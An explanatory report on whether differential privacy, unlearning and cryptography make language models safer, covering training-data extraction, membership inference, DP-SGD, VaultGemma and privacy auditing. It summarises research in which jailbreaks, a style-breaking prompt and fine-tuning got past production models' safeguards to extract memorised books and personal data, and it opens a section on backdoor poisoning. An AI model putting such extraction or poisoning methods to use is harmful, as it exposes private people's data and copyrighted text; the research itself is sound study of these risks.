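# Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning and AI Safety: Whether Differential Privacy, Cryptography and Unlearning Make Models Safer

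## What privacy methods protect and what safety requires

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train and run models on data that somebody wants to keep confidential. Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that no single record can change the result by much. Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen data. Cryptographic protocols let a computer work on inputs it cannot read, and some processors have a protected area meant to achieve the same in hardware. Researchers developed these tools mostly to protect personal data, such as medical records, private messages and search histories.

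More recently, some researchers have proposed using the same tools to make AI systems safer. A method that limits what a model learns from any one record might also limit the harm an attacker can do by planting a record. Deleting someone's home address from a model resembles deleting instructions for growing a pathogen. Methods that let two parties compute jointly on data without showing it to each other could be used by a secretive developer and an outside examiner. But each tool protects a particular secret from a particular party, and safety may depend on something else.

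### Four secrets

People whose emails, forum posts or medical notes end up in training data have an interest in keeping that text from the model's users. Authors and publishers care about training data because of copying, and much of the best measurement work has come out of copyright disputes.

Users also type secrets into their prompts, and the concern here is the company running the model, because it receives every prompt. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) list operators' logging of sensitive conversations among the known risks. They interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024 and found little agreement about which privacy risks are most urgent, and hardly any use of protective techniques beyond anonymisation.

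Developers guard their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, from competitors and thieves, and usually from outside examiners too. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Evaluators need to keep test questions away from developers, or at least out of training data. This failed with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from public code repositories. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. Leaked tests are a safety problem as well as a scientific one, because OpenAI relies on capability measurements when it makes deployment and safety decisions.

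The four parties cannot all have what they want. A provider that cannot read prompts will have trouble noticing a user who is planning an attack, and a developer that shows nobody its weights will have trouble proving which model an examiner has tested.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the optimal solution to this task is to memorize the entire training set. Large models have far too much training data for that and mostly learn general patterns, but they memorize some passages verbatim.

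Memorisation means a model has stored training text closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction is getting that text out, normally by prompting. Membership inference only tries to work out, from the model's behaviour, whether a given record was in the training data. Even that can do harm, for instance if the training set consisted of patients at an HIV clinic. A successful extraction shows that the text was in the training data, because a model cannot memorise text it was never trained on. If extraction fails, membership remains uncertain, because the text may be absent, present but not memorised, or memorised but hard to reach with the prompts tried.

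There is a simple way to measure how extractable a passage is. Split it into a beginning x and a continuation y of n tokens, prompt the model with x, and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a continuation is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would produce a given 50-token continuation only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). When a long continuation has a probability anywhere near that size, the model has almost always memorised it.

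Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of memorisation, using OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 600,000 text samples and ranked them with several measures, one of which compared the model's probability for a sample with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is likely under the model but compresses badly is a good candidate for memorisation. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were verbatim training text, which OpenAI helped confirm. Among these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private people. Some of the text had occurred in only one training document. Model size also mattered. Given the same prompts, the largest GPT-2 could reproduce all the tested web addresses that occurred at least 33 times in one document, while the smallest reproduced none.

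Training a model to act as a chat assistant can hide memorised data without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, using the model then behind ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to 50-token sequences copied from a large collection of web text, against roughly 0.85% for a related model without the chat training. They then found a prompt that made the chatbot abandon its conversational style, and $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct pieces of training data. When they checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

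A raw open-weight model can reveal training data without any such trick. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header drew an average of 374 distinct real addresses from GPT-J-6B, all from the corporate emails in its training set.

### Whole books

A model can memorise little of its training data on average and still memorise some books almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, moved a 100-token window through each of 200 books, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that each of 14 models would complete the second half of the window from the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was 0.1% or more. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from a pirated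 collection of books, and very little of most individual books. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984*, and 91% of the first Harry Potter book was in passages it would complete correctly at least 1% of the time. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the model could produce almost the entire text.

They also ran the procedure on books published after Llama's training ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold. This control makes it very hard to attribute the Harry Potter result to good guessing.

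Commercial models have safeguards such as refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four of these models by supplying the first sentence or so and then repeatedly asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models first required a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, while the other two complied without one. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The experiments date from August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages show how far safeguards could fail then but are weak evidence about current models.

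These results are convincing because the passages are long. A capable model will often produce a short passage correctly by chance, and some published claims of extraction have this flaw. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter. The method succeeds on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it works equally well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, which the model can't have memorised because its training had ended long before.

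Their remedy is a matched comparison. Take N passages that resemble the suspect one but that the model cannot have trained on, score them all in the same way, and compute

p̂ = (1 + number of control passages scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

Only a small p̂ supports a claim of memorisation, and the cut-off limits the rate of false alarms. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B (a model with public training data) completed 7.5% of ten-token training passages exactly, but also 1.8% of comparable passages from outside its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false. The comparison can also reveal memorisation that extraction would miss. For 50-token passages from books, the probability threshold for memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B can be as low as 10⁻²⁷, so a model can demonstrably have memorised a passage that is too unlikely for anyone to obtain by sampling.

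### Telling whether one document was in the training set

Results on membership inference against large language models have been confusing, partly because researchers often compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. An attack could then score well just by distinguishing older topics from newer ones.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this by training over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random subsets of the same web text. For any document, they could then check whether the target model behaved more like the models trained with it or those trained without it. Such attacks are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. Under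 normal training conditions the attack beat guessing but never reached 0.7. Training a small model on each document twice instead of once raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between how easily a document could be extracted and how easily its membership could be inferred, so passing one kind of test is no evidence of passing the other.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's official training after matching 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty and flipping a coin to decide which document of each pair to include. They then compared the resulting model with the publicly released one, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions. With this comparison model, which no real attacker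 would have, the attack's AUC was 0.767 for previously unseen documents inserted once. At a 1% false-positive rate, the basic version of the attack identified 3.8% of the documents used in training. Better calibration, with a separate threshold for each type of document, raised this to 31.4%.

Training data is easier to detect when documents are repeated or pooled. Between four and eight exposures, the attack begins to catch most documents at the same 1% false-alarm rate. With thirteen matched pairs, a statistical test can detect four times out of five that a collection was in the training data. These results come from one small model, but their direction agrees with other findings. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews evidence that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus and on when it appears in training,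 and that near-copies can cause it as well as exact ones. Somebody named on one obscure web page is at less risk than somebody whose details appear on dozens, though the GPT-2 results show that the first person still faces some risk.

### Threat models

A claim that a model is private or safe is incomplete without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses roughly these categories to organise its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

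An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and usually sees only the text that comes back. The provider can filter the answers, limit the number of queries and close the account. An attacker with white-box access holds the weights and faces none of these restrictions. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, draws the same distinction. With the weights, an attacker can compute the exact probability of any passage, including those too improbable ever to be sampled, and choose how the model generates text. This control let Cooper and colleagues reproduce Harry Potter from Llama almost perfectly using beam search, a procedure that follows several likely continuations at once. Ahmed and colleagues could not use beam search through a commercial interface. An attacker with the weights can also train the model further, and a developer who discovers a problem in an open-weight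 model cannot recall the copies.

The customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model, or train it a little more on the customer's own examples, falls between these two. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books outside the fine-tuning set. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This figure calls for caution because it counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and on average at least three quarters of the matched text was in runs of under ten words. The long runs are harder to dismiss. With GPT-4o, passages of over 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*, whereas before fine-tuning the model had never produced a matching run longer than 26 words on any book. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's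 novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, while those trained on machine-written stories reproduced very little. Results from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after its assistant training, also fit the explanation that fine-tuning brings back text the model had already memorized. The raw model reproduced the books readily, the assistant hardly did, and fine-tuning the assistant brought most of the text back.

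Refusals and output filters protect against people who can only send prompts. If someone can retrain the model, protection depends on what the weights contain. This also matters for dangerous knowledge, because a model that seems to have lost it may only be refusing to reveal it.

For other secrets, the attacker is a different party. If users want to hide their prompts, the attacker is the provider. It then matters whether the provider is assumed to run the agreed software but read whatever it can, which cryptographers call honest-but-curious, or to tamper with the software. If the secret is a set of test questions, the attacker is the developer being tested.

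### What safety asks for

Reducing leakage is the goal that privacy and safety fully share. The tests above measure leakage directly, and safety researchers have their own reason to care about it because of contaminated benchmarks.

The knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid rarely sits in one document. Textbooks, papers and forum posts repeat it in different words. A privacy guarantee about single records does not stop a model from learning what many records have in common, and the thirteen-pair result shows how quickly small individual traces add up. Testing for verbatim recall can also miss this knowledge, because a model might be unable to quote a protocol and still be able to explain it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites evidence that the degree of verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict whether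 a model will reveal the information when asked a plain question.

A model resists data poisoning if an attacker who places harmful examples in its training data cannot change its behaviour much. Limiting each record's influence comes closer to providing this protection, but how well it works depends on how many records the attacker controls.

Privacy and safety conflict most directly when a provider tries to detect harmful use of its model, because providers usually do this by looking at users' conversations.

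For an outside check of a model to be trustworthy, the examiner must be able to show that the result is about the model in actual use and that the developer had not seen the questions. The developer also wants to keep its weights private. Such checks are perhaps the most straightforward safety use of privacy technology, because both sides have information to protect and both gain if the check succeeds.

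| Method | Secret it protects | Safety aim claimed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Individual records in the training data | Less leakage; resistance to poisoned data |
| Machine unlearning | Chosen training data | Less leakage; less dangerous knowledge |
| Fully homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it) and secure multi-party computation (computing a joint result from inputs that stay private) | Users' prompts; in a joint test, also weights and test questions | Trustworthy outside checks |
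| Trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) with attestation (a signed statement of which code runs there) | Prompts, weights or test questions, kept from the machine's operator | Trustworthy outside checks; detection of misuse by software inside the protected area |
| Zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals only that a statement is true) | The developer's weights | Trustworthy outside checks |
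| Zero data retention (a promise to keep no prompts or answers after processing) | Users' prompts, once the provider has answered | None; it makes misuse harder to detect |

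## Training with differential privacy: method, guarantee and cost

Someone can only tell from a model that a record was in its training data if the record affected the model. Differential privacy limits the size of that effect. The limit is proved mathematically for the training procedure, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot establish.

### The guarantee

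Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the training method that most later work builds on. They define the guarantee as follows. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the whole training process and its output is the finished model. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. If a model is trained once with your medical record in the data and once without it, the chance that it has any given property in one case is at most e^ε times the chance in the other, plus δ. If ε and δ were both zero, nobody's record would make any difference, so the model would learn nothing from the data.

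The δ term allows for a small chance that the e^ε limit fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could satisfy the definition.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines the model and declares the record a member or a non-member, and let S be the set of models that lead to the verdict "member". If D contains the record and D′ does not, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attacker's true positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate. Therefore

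true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of members. In the OLMo experiment described earlier, the best-calibrated attack identified 31.4% at the same false positive rate. A guarantee of ε = 2 for each document would have ruled out that result.

Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, write the two together as a lower bound on the false negative rate β (the share of members the attacker misses) at a false positive rate α:

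β ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^−ε (1 − δ − α)}

With a negligible δ, this gives the following ceilings on the share of members that any attacker can catch.

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Researchers often report results at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee barely limits membership inference. The training can still be useful, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record and has the model's parameters, and real attackers know much less. Reconstructing a whole record is also harder than detecting that it was in the training data, and even very large values of ε have protected against reconstruction in experiments. But at ε = 8, the evidence for protection comes mostly from experiments rather than the theorem.

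*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also states that no later computation on the trained model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again. This is an advantage for open-weight models. Fine-tuning made some chat models reproduce memorised novels that their safeguards had hidden. If a model was trained with differential privacy, fine-tuning can't reveal more about a record than the guarantee allows, unless the new training data contains that record.

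### One step of private training

Abadi and colleagues limit each example's influence during training, using a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). They rejected the simplest approach, which is to train normally and add noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how much one example can change the final weights of a neural network. Without one, the noise would have to be large enough for the worst case, which would make the model useless.

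In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for it: a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the model's error. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD works like this:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
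2. Calculate the gradient g of each example separately, and its length ‖g‖.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Gradients longer than C shrink to length C and keep their direction; shorter ones stay the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the parameters as usual.
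6. Add the step's privacy cost to the running total.

In a simple example, the model has two parameters, and C and σ are both 1. A batch of four examples has the gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0), (0, −0.5) and (−0.3, 0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other three are shorter than 1 and stay unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.7). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.9), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.6), and dividing by four gives (0.1, 0.4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (−0.01, −0.04).

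Ordinary training would have used the plain average, (0.825, 0.975), which comes almost entirely from the example with the large gradient. After clipping, that example can shift the sum by a distance of at most 1, the same as the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, so someone who sees the update can't be confident that the example was included.

The noise has also made the update much less accurate. A larger batch reduces this error. With 400,000 examples instead of four, the noise added to the sum stays the same size while the useful part of the sum grows, so the noise in the average falls from 0.25 to 0.0000025.

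### Counting the budget

Every step leaks a little information, and a training run has thousands of steps. Two things keep the total down. An example is missing from most batches, so the average cost of a step shrinks roughly in proportion to q. And because the noise is fresh each time, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of ε, DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

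σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε

where c is a constant. Their proof follows a quantity called the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability with the record and its probability without. They bound the moments of this random quantity (averages that describe its spread and its extremes), add the bounds up over all steps, and convert the total into ε and δ only at the end. They called the procedure the moments accountant.

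"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example of how much the calculated ε depends on the accounting method. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, for the same noise and the same model. At a 1% false positive rate, an ε of 9.34 rules out almost nothing, while an ε of 1.26 means that no attacker can identify more than about 3.5% of the members of the training set. A published ε is therefore a proven upper limit on privacy loss, and a better proof can lower it without retraining.

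### What counts as one record

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what a record is. A patient might write thirty long blog posts about an illness. If each record is a sequence (a fixed-length piece of text), the guarantee covers each piece of each post separately. If each record is a document, it covers each post separately, and if each record is all of one user's text, it covers everything the patient wrote. The same ε = 2 is a much stronger guarantee for a user than for a sequence. If thirty sequences all mention the diagnosis, the guarantee for the thirty together is far weaker than for one.

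Protecting users is harder than protecting sequences, because there are fewer users and the noise has to hide more text from each one. Developers also need to know who wrote each piece of text. Text from the open web rarely comes with that information, so developers who train on it tend to protect sequences.

### How private training scales

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how language models improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for equivalent formulas for models trained with DP-SGD. At the time, the largest models trained with differential privacy had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

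They trained BERT models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient, which was 0.25 in the worked example above. They modelled the final error as a function of this ratio, the number of parameters and the number of steps, then used privacy accounting software to find the ratio that a given privacy budget, dataset and batch size allows.

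The best private models turn out to be much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations to spend, the optimum is about 10⁸ parameters with privacy and about 10¹⁰ without. The cost of training explains why. It is roughly

6 × parameters × examples per batch × tokens per example × steps

so a fixed amount of computing forces a choice between a bigger model and bigger batches. In ordinary training, batches beyond a certain size bring little benefit. In private training they dilute the noise, and the best plan is to spend heavily on them and economise on parameters. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 training tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found good ratios between 1,000 and 100,000.

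Extra computing power eventually stops reducing the error. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, the error reached its minimum at around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. This follows from the formula for σ. The batch size B equals qN, so once batches are large, the noise the guarantee requires grows in proportion to B, and σ/B settles at a level proportional to √T/(Nε), regardless of batch size. The developer then needs more data or a weaker guarantee to reduce the error further. A larger ε also brings little improvement if the batches are too small.

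Very loose privacy budgets offer a poor tradeoff. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, yet the best allocation of computing power at that setting still looked more like the best allocation at ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training. For a private model with one billion parameters, they suggest using data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations.

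These are extrapolations, because all the experiments used batches of 1,024 examples and McKenna and colleagues inferred the effect of larger batches from the noise-batch ratio. But the first large test of the approach went well.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the data mixture used for its Gemma 2 models. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, with σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The total was about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. The team predicted the final training error to within 1% using a modified version of the scaling laws.

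The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size with a newer design, and with GPT-2 1.5B from 2019. The scores are percentages from the technical report, and the test names come from Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
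| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement, summarises the gap as about five years of progress. That is roughly fair, though somewhat generous to VaultGemma on a few tests. GPT-2 beats it on HellaSwag, and its ARC-Challenge score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge looks oddly high, however, since it beats Gemma 3's. The comparison with Gemma 3 also reflects other improvements in training as well as the performance lost to privacy. Still, the gap is largest on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on having learned particular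 facts.

No larger language model trained privately from scratch appears to have been released since VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of private pre-training.

To test for memorisation, Google sampled about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model reproduced none of them, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens wrong. Every other Gemma model showed some memorisation on the same kind of test.

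*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a very different result from a harder test, which used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

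The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers single sequences, and most passages in a random sample of web text occur only once or a few times. Google's sampling could put a document into the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate records. Diwan and colleagues could not check that their passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they had no matched control passages, so the model may have guessed some of the 7.6%. But one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of apparently random characters that a model could hardly have guessed. Private training made a modest difference for widely copied text, as one should expect from a sequence-level guarantee.

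### Private fine-tuning

Most organisations that want a private model would start from one that somebody else has trained on public data, and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on their own. The model has then already learned grammar and general knowledge without the noise that DP-SGD adds during training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, reports that for image generators too, private training from scratch is very expensive and often gives worse results than private fine-tuning.

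When only the fine-tuning uses differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Anything the model memorised from the web beforehand is still there, and the VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The guarantee may still be enough for a hospital that wants to protect its own patient notes. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the approach to a programming assistant fine-tuned on private code. *DP-SelFT* (2026) aims to reduce the damage from the noise by selecting which layers of the model receive noisy updates.

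Ramesh and colleagues measured what a privately fine-tuned model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics and 231 on scientific topics that were added to Wikipedia later. They then had the model write articles from their titles alone, split these into individual claims, and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

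| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, fine-tuning at ε = 8 had no measurable benefit, even though the formal protection at that level is already weak. The differences are small and the automatic checker is imperfect, but human reviewers saw the same pattern. Among the better articles on AI topics, they found support in the source text for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. The private model wrote false statements in place of facts it had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew.

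On many of the science topics, the private model got more facts wrong even though it had better perplexity, a standard quality measure based on how well a model predicts text. Studies that report only perplexity may therefore understate how much private training degrades a model.

### Why rare cases suffer most

A guarantee that hides single records must also hide anything the model could learn only from a single record. In the worked example, one record could shift the sum of gradients by at most 1, which is about the size of the noise. If a hundred records in the batch all shifted the sum in the same direction, they could move it by up to 100, and the noise would hardly matter. The model can therefore learn common patterns but misses rare ones. Clipping makes this worse. An unusual example often has a large gradient because the model handles it badly, and clipping removes most of that gradient.

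Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but generally does learn one that occurs in many. This is desirable when the rare fact is a private phone number but not when it is a side effect of an uncommon drug, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, repeating each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The thresholds would be different for a large training run, because hiding a record among billions takes far less noise than hiding it in a tiny dataset. But VaultGemma shows a similar weakness at full scale. On scientific topics that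 Wikipedia added after 2020, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL, which finished training before those articles existed, scored 39.1%.

DP-SGD also tends to lose more accuracy on minority groups. If few of the training examples come from speakers of a certain dialect or patients with a certain condition, their gradients add up to less, and the noise hides more of what distinguishes them. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists amplifying existing biases among DP-SGD's known problems. An average score can hide this loss because the groups that lose the most accuracy contribute least to the average. More data from the affected group or a larger ε helps, but with a fixed dataset and privacy budget, the guarantee itself limits how much the model can learn from a small group.

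### Auditing a claimed budget

The theorem applies to the algorithm on paper, and a programming error can break the guarantee without any visible sign. Auditors therefore attack the trained model and check whether they do better than the claimed ε allows. Rearranging the membership bound gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If an attack correctly identifies 20% of the training set's members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer's claim that ε = 2 would then be false, provided the difference is too large to be due to chance.

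Auditors usually plant their own test records, known as canaries, in the training data. Early audits trained the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without a canary, which is infeasible for a large language model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) solved this by using many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and gives every canary a score. In the version that *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes, the score is how well the model predicts the canary. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

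If δ is negligible, each guess about a fair coin flip is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88% for ε = 2. If the model satisfied ε = 2, an auditor making 100 guesses would get at least 97 right less than 0.2% of the time. An auditor who gets 97 right can therefore reject the claim that ε = 2 with some confidence.

An audit can show that a claimed privacy budget is too low, but it can't confirm the budget, because a better attack might reveal more leakage. The leakage that audits demonstrate is often well below the proven limit. *UniAud* (2025) cites audits of image models with a proven limit of ε = 4. The best earlier attack using only the model's outputs demonstrated an ε of about 1.3, and attacks with access to the training process demonstrated about 2.2. The true leakage lies between the demonstrated figures and 4.

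Much recent work tries to narrow this gap by designing better canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports demonstrated values several times higher than before, but the gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise leaves little to detect. The best canary depends on the purpose. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), bizarre text gives the strongest signal and comes closest to the worst case, while canaries that resemble the real data are better for reassuring people that records like theirs are safe. Repeating a canary tests how well the training protects a secret that several records share. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the auditors planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers at six levels of repetition.

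Audits have also exposed a possible flaw in widely used software. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but the program then divides that sum by a batch size. This is harmless if the divisor is a constant fixed in advance. If it is the actual number of examples in the batch, one extra record increases the divisor and makes the noise very slightly smaller. The change is undetectable in one coordinate, but an attacker can detect it by estimating the noise level across a great many coordinates. Wang and colleagues calculated how much this weakens the privacy guarantee. They argue that dividing by the expected batch size creates the same problem, because it also depends on the number of records in the dataset.

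In audits of single training steps, four published methods all leaked more information than the standard analysis permits. Three of them use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training. The audits used small image datasets because tight audits of large ones would take too much computing power, so the size of the problem in a real language model is unclear. VaultGemma probably does not have this problem, because its accounting compares a dataset with a copy in which one record is blank, so both have the same number of records.

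Outsiders usually can't insert canaries into a training run. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a way to audit a model after its release, by comparing records known to be in the training data with others known not to be. Because records weren't randomly assigned to the two sets, the sets may differ in topic or date as well as membership, a problem that also distorted the results of earlier membership studies. The method corrects for such differences statistically, so the reliability of its results depends on how well the correction works.

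## Whether differential privacy protects against poisoned data and dangerous knowledge

Attackers who poison training data often want a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until its input contains a trigger they chose, such as an odd string of characters. If private training limits how much any one record can affect a model, it should also limit the effect of any one malicious record. This defence doesn't require anyone to identify the malicious record, which is useful because attackers try to make poison look ordinary.

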